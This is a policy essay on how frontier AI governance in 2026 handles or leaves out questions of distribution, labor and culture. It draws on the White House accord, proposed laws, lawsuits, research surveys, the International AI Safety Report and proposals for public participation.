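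The companies met the president's AI task force on December 3 and each agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

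Companies in finance also normally hire their own auditors, but the law requires those audits, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does one badly. AI auditors don't yet have settled standards, and the accord leaves the signatories to work those out among themselves. The government might make this arrangement more formal. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Stockbrokers have such a body, and Clayton once ran the agency that supervises it.

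The accord gives authority to company staff, auditors, a few board members and the president's advisers. The task force has no statutory power (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Congress, the states, workers and customers have no part in the arrangement. If an auditor found that a model met every standard but would put a million people out of work, the auditor would have nothing to report under the four layers.

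### Three attempts to move the decision

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the accord but also wanted a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

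This would move the final decision from the companies to federal officials, a large change from the accord. Those officials would depend on the evaluators, since few other people could tell them whether a training run was dangerous. None of the measures gives workers or consumers a say. Amodei has often warned that AI could eliminate a great many office jobs, but he treats that as a matter for other policies. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. His objection is about who benefits from a safety rule, and it's fair to raise it about any company that helps to write one, but it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary.

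Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason reported. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Two elected politicians had cited a danger as grounds for not doing the research at all, an option that Dworkin found missing at Asilomar.

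Congress would make the main decision under this bill, and the new department would gain the most authority afterward. But someone in that department, probably an AI researcher, would have to judge whether a particular system had a precursor trait. Sanders has also proposed a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Those proposals deal with who gains from AI even if it never becomes dangerous. A ban would protect some jobs as a side effect, but it would not limit automation by models that remained legal. By December the bill had not become law, and Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

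The third attempt was a lawsuit. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy organization, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites public warnings by several of the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives can make such warnings to persuade legislators to act, but the plaintiffs argue that a business that believes them shouldn't be selling the product.

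The main California law of this kind was written to address problems such as false advertising and hidden fees. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, although an organization can sometimes qualify by showing that it had to spend resources fighting the practice. So people who sue because they fear for humanity may have to prove an economic injury before a court will consider their safety argument, much as California's legislators needed an economic reason to stop nuclear reactors in 1976.

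If the case gets that far, a judge would decide it without a jury and could order the companies to stop a practice or return money, but couldn't award damages. The judge would have no say over who should own the models or share in the profits. Workers who expect to lose their jobs could at most be witnesses, and only if their losses were related to the unfair practice. A judge is also an odd choice to decide whether the world should build superintelligence, and may well conclude that legislators should decide. But the companies would have to answer their critics in public and, if the case went to trial, under oath, which nobody has asked of them under the White House accord.

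## Does frontier AI governance leave out distribution and culture?

The unions that wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit thought AI safety had no room for people who were losing their jobs. Lazar and Nelson asked who gets to decide which harms count, and many researchers who study discrimination felt pushed aside too. Together these complaints amount to a charge that the governance of frontier AI leaves out distributive and cultural questions. The charge is too vague to test as it stands, but it contains at least four claims that are easier to check:

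- Safety researchers don't study who gains from AI or how people want to live with it.
- Official assessments of AI risk omit these subjects.
- Nobody who represents workers or artists has a part in writing or reviewing the assessments.
- Talk of catastrophe makes the public worry less about harms that are already happening.

### What safety researchers study

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers that were mainly about making AI safe, selected from an initial 2,783. The search ended on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, as when a program misreads a blurred photograph. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction,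 and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

So published safety research, at least up to 2023, was not mostly about human extinction. (Much of the discussion of extinction takes place on online forums, which the review didn't cover.) But none of the eight types of risk concerns who gains or loses from AI. The reviewers would also have missed many papers on that subject, because they searched for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" and rejected papers that weren't motivated by a need for safe AI. A paper on AI and wages, for example, might use none of those words.

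Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and in 2025 they slightly outnumbered papers on AI ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing.

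Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva counted a paper as safety research if it dealt with aligning, understanding or securing very capable systems, and assigned most work on social bias to ethics. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk didn't count as mentioning harm to people, even though a catastrophe would presumably harm many people. Silva acknowledges that the definitions affect the results and offers measures that don't depend on them. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Research showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English appeared as work on ethics, even though the filters are themselves a safety measure.

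Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe either. Of these papers, 28, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to provoke them into misbehaving in tests, or how to train them to behave.

By Silva's count, labor, including the work of people who prepare data for AI, was the main subject of 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers. Copyright and consent to the use of data were the main subject of 190. Another 883 dealt with whether programs allocate things such as loans fairly, which is a question of distribution. But Silva's list of twenty ethics subjects includes neither who owns AI companies nor how to divide their profits. The claim about research is therefore largely true of safety papers, and nearly as true of ethics papers on ownership and profit. Economists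 and lawyers do study these subjects, but they mostly publish elsewhere.

### Two fields with different questions

In a second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from AI laboratories and research institutes. Some problems appeared almost entirely in one group. Ethics researchers studied software that manages workers, conflicts between people's values, data taken without consent, and decisions that nobody can appeal. Safety researchers studied AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals a system learns from.

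The two fields also share several problems but often ask different questions about them. Both are interested in where training data comes from, for example. Ethics researchers ask whether it includes somebody's intellectual property and who is accountable for using it, while safety researchers ask whether the model has memorized it and what the model can do as a result. A novelist whose book is in the data would care mainly about the ethics researchers' questions.

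According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the wording of safety papers has grown more like that of ethics papers, though they caution that the cause may simply be AI writing tools making all scientific papers sound alike. They also describe four ways the safety and ethics sides deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, sharing a conference without really engaging, and looking for problems to solve together. People who share a conference without engaging may agree that one side will handle fairness and the other alignment. The Bletchley organizers made a similar arrangement when they left mass automation to other bodies. Under such arrangements, a subject that belongs partly to both sides may not get proper attention from either.

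Safety and ethics researchers also tend to write papers with people in their own camp. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. Among pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent in the same network with the labels randomly shuffled.

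Roytburg and Miller call the links between the two camps fragile because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths from one to the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the figure was 53 percent with shuffled labels, and most academic networks depend heavily on a few people who collaborate widely. The divide is real, but 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers have at least some interest in both.

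### Jobs in two editions of a safety report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is the clearest evidence against the claim that frontier AI governance simply leaves out distribution and culture. Its preliminary version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already covered the labor market, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research, the dominance of a few companies, and copyright. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), gave each of these topics its own section, though the next edition was narrower.

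| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Own section | Own section |
| Inequality between countries in AI research | Own section | No section |
| Market concentration | Own section | No section |
| Bias | Own section | No longer covered |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | Own sections | No longer covered |
| Human autonomy | No section | Own section |
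| Culture | No section | No section |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes under a quarter of its chapter on risks to effects across society, down from about two-fifths in the 2025 edition. Both editions call these effects systemic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems to complement other work on the wider concerns, particularly that of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. Market power still comes up in a foreword, where India's technology minister mentions concentration of power.

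There is a reasonable case for a narrower scope, since a report that covers everything takes longer to write, and there was already far more published research on bias than on AI systems that evade control. But choosing what to cover also sets priorities. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticized the 2025 edition for listing risks without explaining who had chosen them or how. The 2026 edition at least gives a reason, though the UN panel it points to had not yet published anything.

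The International AI Safety Report's section on jobs assesses evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports mixed findings. Demand had fallen for easily replaced work such as writing and translation but had risen for skills such as machine learning, with no significant effect on total employment so far. Junior workers in exposed occupations might be doing worse. According to Computer Weekly, experts also disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for lost ones.

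A minister could learn from this roughly how many translators may lose work, but not whether they should get compensation or whether the company that replaced them should pay. The report recommends no policies on any subject, including weapons, so it isn't singling out labor. But it still turns a question about distribution into a forecast, much as the Red Book's scheme put fairness after the estimate of harm.

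Culture is covered less well than jobs. The section on human autonomy comes closest to addressing it, since it discusses evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken people's memory and critical thinking. That evidence bears on which abilities people want to keep, but the section treats losing a skill as a risk, and a community might also want to keep a skill because practicing it is part of who they are.

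The third claim, about who takes part, is half right, but social scientists and poorer countries did take part. The senior advisers in 2026 included the economist Daron Acemoglu, as well as Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who had both criticized narrow ideas of AI safety. The labor economist David Autor was an informal reviewer. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia, nominated experts. Old Ways, New, an Indigenous-led consultancy in Australia, reviewed both editions.

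Trade unions and artists' organizations were left out. The reviewers in 2026 included 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and about 30 organizations listed as civil society. None was a union, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. A union can state what its members would accept. Economists have no authority to do that, though they can describe what happens to workers as well as a union can, and perhaps more impartially.

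### What companies mean by safety

The companies that build frontier models define safety for themselves, and their definitions have practical force while laws remain limited. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected up to July 2025. The companies discussed many dangers, from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and systems that deceive their makers. They described safety as a responsibility shared with governments, users and civil society.

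De and colleagues found that the documents were much vaguer about accountability, or who must answer for actual harm. The companies presented themselves as indispensable experts, set up internal safety committees, and welcomed regulation if it was limited. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

This was an interpretive study with a critical starting point, and its search terms included "responsibility", so finding companies discussing responsibility was to be expected. Companies have also asked for stronger rules since then. But the basic observation is easy to check against frontier developers' safety frameworks, which state how dangerous a model must become before the developer acts. According to Silva, most frameworks have such thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not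 for discrimination. The exceptions are Nvidia, under whose framework an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, whose framework also covers discriminatory results.

Most AI companies consider discrimination, but it is seldom grounds for stopping a release. Concerns about jobs and ownership are even less likely to stop one. A developer might warn that its model will replace many office workers and still have no internal rule under which that could delay the release.

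### A word that keeps widening

Researchers have been using the word "safety" more broadly. Engineers traditionally call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that in AI the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as a chatbot leaving its user anxious or lonely. On this account, extinction and discrimination are both additions, so neither those who focus on extinction nor those who focus on discrimination can claim to be defending the original meaning.

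One of their examples is the British institute's early promise to study systemic discrimination, which the government withdrew in February 2025. So the broad meaning has spread among researchers, while some officials have gone back to a narrow one.

Fearnley and Habli see advantages in the wider meaning of safety, because developers have to specify which harms they have considered. They also report objections. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers. The comparison is good, but it works only because other American agencies do handle discrimination and unemployment.

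In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would instead count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on the use of artists' pictures without permission and on private concentrations of power. They also want researchers who study social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety. This would address much of the complaint from researchers who study discrimination.

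Yet even their definition leaves out distributive questions that aren't about harm. Suppose AI made every household in a country $500 a year richer and 1,000 shareholders a billion dollars richer each. Nobody would lose money, so a body that looked only for financial harm would have nothing to investigate, but voters might still want to discuss how the gains were split.

### Whether extinction is a distraction

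Many critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

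The items about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people also became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause those immediate harms. The second experiment gave the critics a little support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Throughout, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

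The claim about public attention has failed in the tests run so far. But those experiments measured opinions right after a few minutes' reading, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also can't settle the more important claim, that officials get distracted. Readers can worry about two things at once, but a ministry has a limited budget, and if it hires ten specialists in biological weapons, it can hire ten fewer labor economists.

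### Where the missing questions go

Officials who leave a subject out of AI safety usually explain that another body is dealing with it. That is often true, but whether it justifies leaving the subject out depends on what the other body can decide and who has to follow its decisions.

| Venue | What it can decide | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright courts | Whether a company may copy particular works | AI developers |
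| Competition authorities | Whether a company is unfairly shutting out rivals, or may merge with one | AI developers |
| State attorneys general | Whether a charity's assets still serve its purpose | Developers with a charity in their structure |
| Labor ministries | How employers must treat workers | Employers, including those that use AI |
| UNESCO and the UN scientific panel | What to recommend or report on almost any subject, including culture | Nobody |

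Courts have had the most visible effect, through copyright cases. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not, and the settlement gave authors money for the piracy but no share of what the model earns. A Munich court was harder on OpenAI that November, ruling that it had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorized. Judges can order developers to compensate songwriters, but they have no power to consider how AI will affect songwriting as a whole.

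Competition authorities can also give orders. In December 2025, Italy's authority told Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Britain's authority, however, concluded in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. These authorities protect competition, so they might well be satisfied if five companies competed fiercely, even if those companies together took most of the gains from AI.

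The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the most direct decision about ownership. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it wanted a more conventional corporate structure, they had to decide whether to object. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead. The charity kept control and about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The attorneys general used part of their power over who owned a leading AI developer to get promises about safety. Delaware's conditions included a rule that directors must consider only the company's mission, and not its shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

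Labor law mostly reaches the customers of AI companies. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to adopt rules under which only a human may dismiss someone who works through a delivery or ride-hailing app. In 2023 American screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Both rules address real grievances, but neither stops a developer from building a model that writes scripts. In March 2025 New York's labor department began asking employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. The answers may help the department count lost jobs, but they don't give it the power to prevent layoffs.

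UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, has the widest agenda. Its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted, is not binding but has chapters on culture and on the economy and labor. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Roytburg and Miller point out that the recommendation doesn't deal with long-term catastrophic risks, so the safety side isn't alone in leaving subjects out. The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 experts whose reports are meant to inform policy but not prescribe it.

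The bodies that can bind AI developers do so on narrow grounds, and those that can discuss inequality or culture in general have no binding power. Legislatures are an exception, since they could tax AI companies or give the public a share in them, but the main laws on frontier models do neither. Governments do handle parts of distribution, but case by case and usually after the technology is in use, while the rules on catastrophic risk apply to the models themselves.

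### The mathematicians' declaration

Professions can also defend a way of life, at least among their own members. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it, which is what mathematicians really want.

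In AI safety, "misalignment" usually describes a system that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, often because they rewarded something easy to measure instead of what they wanted. The mathematicians applied the term to the companies. Their complaint is cultural because it concerns what mathematics is for, and it can be right even if nobody is injured. It is also partly about distribution, since young mathematicians make their careers by solving problems that a company's model may now solve first.

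The signatories had about as much prestige as any group of scholars can have, and they used the vocabulary of the field they were addressing, but the companies kept going. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, less than four weeks after the declaration, and on December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to a decades-old problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Mathematicians have more control over credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, and journals and hiring committees could enforce that. But Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of its papers, according to Quanta Magazine, and hiring committees have little influence over a company because it doesn't need academic jobs.

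## Does leaving these questions out matter?

Courts, competition authorities and labor ministries each deal with a small part of the question of who gains from AI, and hardly anyone with binding powers deals with culture. Some people see this as an injustice, while others see a sensible division of labor in which a safety body does one difficult job and leaves political questions to politicians.

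### A say in the aims

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for far more powerful AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, pointed out that the statement mentioned society only once, as a beneficiary. She thinks people are owed a say in "what they're being both protected from and disrupted for". Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* gives another reason: companies build AI models out of the public's information.

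Residents can reasonably expect a say in whether their city builds an airport, even though nobody wants passengers to vote on the thickness of an airplane's wing. The argument for giving the public a say therefore holds for aims, even if it fails for methods. People already have some say through elections, but elections leave out many of those affected. A call-center worker in Manila may lose her job to an American company's model, and she can't vote for Congress.

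The public might still choose a narrow agenda. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, who could each name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got 21.3 percent of the answers, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers got 9.1 percent. A government that concentrated on danger wouldn't necessarily be ignoring its voters, but it couldn't know without asking them.

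### What "safe" gets taken to mean

An official who finds a model safe has usually tested it for a few particular dangers. A minister may then tell parliament that experts have approved the model, and a school may take that as advice to buy it. Sometimes the law treats a finding of safety as permission. Under the proposed SELF DRIVE Act, for example, an adequate safety case would stop cities from restricting robotaxis to protect drivers' wages.

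More careful wording would prevent some of this. Nobody would mistake "this model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon" for an opinion about jobs. But clearer wording wouldn't help a city that has lost its power to say no.

Early technical choices can also settle who owns a technology and who depends on it. Suppose a hospital builds its records system around one company's model and trains its staff to use it. When legislators start to debate who should control medical AI five years later, the hospital can't afford to switch, and the company can raise its prices. In the company's defense, nobody could have known at the start which choices would matter, and debating all of them would have delayed useful tools. A cheaper rival may also appear, since software is easier to replace than a reactor. The argument is therefore strongest where switching is expensive.

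### When losing influence is the danger

Some distributive harms may be safety harms even in the narrowest sense. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or any terrorist making a virus. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy.
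2. Another reason is that these systems need people. In the United States, pay for labor comes to about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending to about 70 percent.
3. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose out to companies that don't. People then lose their wages, and with them their power as customers and strikers.
4. Governments start to live on taxes from AI profits. They come to resemble states that live on oil revenue, which can afford to neglect their citizens. Automated police and soldiers also can't refuse an order out of sympathy for a crowd.
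5. Losses in one area make the others harder to defend, because companies can use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

Culture is relevant to this argument because harmful ideas have always depended on human believers. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the natural remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would only shift the burden from the economy to the state, because citizens would come to depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them.

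All of this is a forecast, and it assumes that AI will replace human work almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is only suggestive. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Its experience is also a reason to discuss the matter early, while governments still need their citizens.

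If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, a safety institute could test every model, pass them all and still miss the danger, because each model might do exactly what its user asked. They suggest measuring things like AI's share of GDP and how much popular culture people still make themselves, which labor economists are better suited to do than virologists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) already describes one path to catastrophe in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic necessities. It places much of the remedy outside the AI companies, in how society adopts AI and looks after people's needs.

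But this makes distribution a safety question only when it could cause a disaster, and still leaves out an unequal split of the gains that endangers nobody.

### The case for a narrow job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, wants different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use AI to make fair loans (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). He argues that these are different problems, and that people usually think better about different problems separately. He also suspected some bias researchers of broadening the word "safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson replied that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had used the word broadly from the start, and that the British institute was changing its meaning.

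Who used the word first doesn't matter much. Yudkowsky is right that a donor or a voter should know which project they are paying for. Separate names would also make a finding of "safe" harder to misread. But a separate name wouldn't give the fair-loans project an office, a budget or the power to stop anything.

A public body is easier to judge when it has a single task. If an office that screens AI models for the ability to help make biological weapons lets a dangerous one through, legislators can ask why. If the same office also had to protect jobs and minority languages, it could defend almost any decision as a reasonable compromise. But this advantage is smaller for rare catastrophes than for road accidents, because a year without a catastrophe may mean that the office did well, that it was lucky, or that the danger was never very large.

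People who disagree about taxes can still agree that nobody should release a plague, and that agreement helped bring China and the United States to Bletchley Park. Albergotti reported that people at a White House advisory meeting worried that a broader definition would turn AI safety into what conservatives call "woke AI". Later events partly supported this worry. When Britain and the United States renamed their AI institutes in 2025, both kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks, while Britain dropped its work on bias. But a government that dislikes a subject may drop it whatever it is called.

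Campaigners for AI safety had a similar argument in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the commentator Anton Leicht's fear that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns, an "omnicause", will drop extinction risk before it gets a law passed. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress listens to organized voters, and that hundreds of people will turn out over jobs and surveillance but not over extinction. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. In the Swiss survey, though, slightly more people were very worried about uncontrollable AI (63 percent) than about job losses (59 percent), so the ranking may depend on the country and the wording. Leicht and McCoy disagree mostly about how to get a law passed, and a broad coalition could still pass one that gives a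 safety office a single narrow job.

Broad laws can also stall. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as hiring and housing. The Trump administration criticized it, other critics blamed it for driving business away, and legislators postponed it. In March 2026 it still hadn't taken effect, and a working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a rewrite, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told Birkeland (2026) that he wanted people to be able to find out about a decision and correct it. The law dealt with only one kind of harm, but it drew wide opposition because it applied to so many industries.

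A narrow mandate does not protect against capture, because companies have most of the expertise in a technical subject. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that the companies would engage these evaluators and also define the risk levels the evaluators judge against.

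In an emergency, it makes sense to deal with the danger first, since nobody can share the gains from AI if everyone is dead. But a fire crew that rightly enters a building without asking who owns it isn't entitled to decide who gets the land afterward. Some people would simply put survival first, but taken literally, that would justify giving all AI to one company forever in exchange for a tiny reduction in risk, which few people would accept. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, survival partly depends on who keeps economic and political power.

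### When exclusion does harm

Much of this disagreement goes away once people specify which decision they mean. Leaving a distributive or cultural question out of a safety decision does the most harm under three conditions:

- No other body has the power to answer the question.
- The safety decision settles the question in practice, whether or not anyone intended that.
- The result would be hard to reverse.

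If one of these is missing, the harm is usually much smaller. For instance, choosing a test for whether a model can help someone make nerve gas doesn't decide anything about wages or ways of life, so chemists can make that choice themselves.

Deciding who may use a highly capable model is harder. Suppose a company has built one that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could copy and run it. It could sell access to everybody, with safeguards. Or it could give the model to only 50 organizations, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get anything as good. A safety office recommends the last option.

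That recommendation also settles a question of distribution, because the organizations on the list get protection first and a powerful tool before their competitors do. If the list is mostly large banks and technology companies, small hospitals will have to wait, and some customers will move their money to the banks that have the model.

A small water company that was left out would probably have nobody to complain to. A competition authority might help a rival that the developer had shut out unfairly, but no general law entitles a water company to use a model. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work, so some people who are harmed can't get redress.

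The options differ most in how hard they are to reverse. A company can widen a limited release later, but nobody can recall published weights. That is a strong argument for letting specialists in cyberattacks decide whether the weights are too dangerous to publish. But a limited release can have lasting effects too. The water company loses little if it lasts six weeks, but if it lasts two years, the banks on the list may keep the customers they gained.

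So the safety office should be able to keep the model off the open internet, but it has no special claim to choose the 50. Another public authority could set the criteria, perhaps reserving places for small hospitals and utilities, and review the list every few months. The safety office could still reject an applicant that can't keep the model secure.

Even the decision whether to publish a model's weights is partly about who benefits, because a university in a poor country could run a published model without depending on an American company. A grave danger should outweigh that benefit, but if the danger is slight, someone ought to weigh the two. In 2024 a US government agency asked the public about published weights and received 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals, according to Aaronson and Moreno's *Lost in Translation* (2025). The anonymous commenters strongly favored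 openness. That July the agency recommended against restrictions for the time being, but Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had responded to the comments.

### What each remedy gives up

Governments have tried at least four ways of bringing excluded questions back.

| Remedy | Earlier example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authorities | American nuclear power, with safety federal and cost left to the states | A single comparison of dangers and costs |
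| Opt-outs | The EU's 2015 rules on growing GM crops | Common rules, and any protection from effects that cross borders |
| Wider statutory criteria | Norway's Gene Technology Act | A clear standard for judging the regulator |
| Lay boards | The Cambridge review board of 1976 | Speed and specialist knowledge |

For the list of 50, separate authorities look best, because the danger is fairly easy to separate from the question of access. Legislators would have to give the second authority real power over developers, or it could only hear complaints. People would also be tempted to present one kind of objection as the other, as Vermont's legislators did with their reactor.

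Opting out works for cultural questions that a community can settle for itself. A school district can decide that its pupils will write essays without AI, and people elsewhere lose nothing. But a town can't opt out of a cyberattack, and a translator can't opt out when her customers switch to software.

Wider criteria would let the safety office consider whether small hospitals are on the list, so two bodies couldn't each leave the question to the other. But companies would find decisions harder to predict and easier to challenge. Officials also might not use the new criteria, since Norway's mostly kept citing health and the environment.

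Lay members can work alongside experts without halting research. *We've Been Here Before* (Aidinoff and Kaiser) recalls that since the 1970s, American boards that review federally funded research on human subjects have had to include at least one member who represents nonscientific concerns. But a single member is easy to outvote. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies of ordinary people should set values and the limits of emergency powers in advance, and afterward review what officials did. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or handling an emergency, which require speed, special knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Under this plan, a citizens' panel could write the criteria for the list of 50 before anyone needed it, and check a year later whether officials had followed them.

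Some proposals are more ambitious. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries of randomly chosen citizens for safety, economic transition and rights, with another jury to resolve conflicts among them. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public own governing stakes in powerful AI companies and share in the wealth they create. Public ownership would address the distributive question more directly than any board could, but it would be less simple than regulating a company from outside. A government that shared in the profits might also become less eager to slow the company down, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was slow to question the industry it promoted.

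### What public-input exercises have changed

Companies and universities have recently asked ordinary people about AI in several large exercises, with modest results. OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers to difficult prompts, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with a model applying the Spec about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political, sexual and graphic content, and over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

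The participants had real influence, since OpenAI agreed to change the document. But OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions, and it said that changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should build the next model or who should profit from it.

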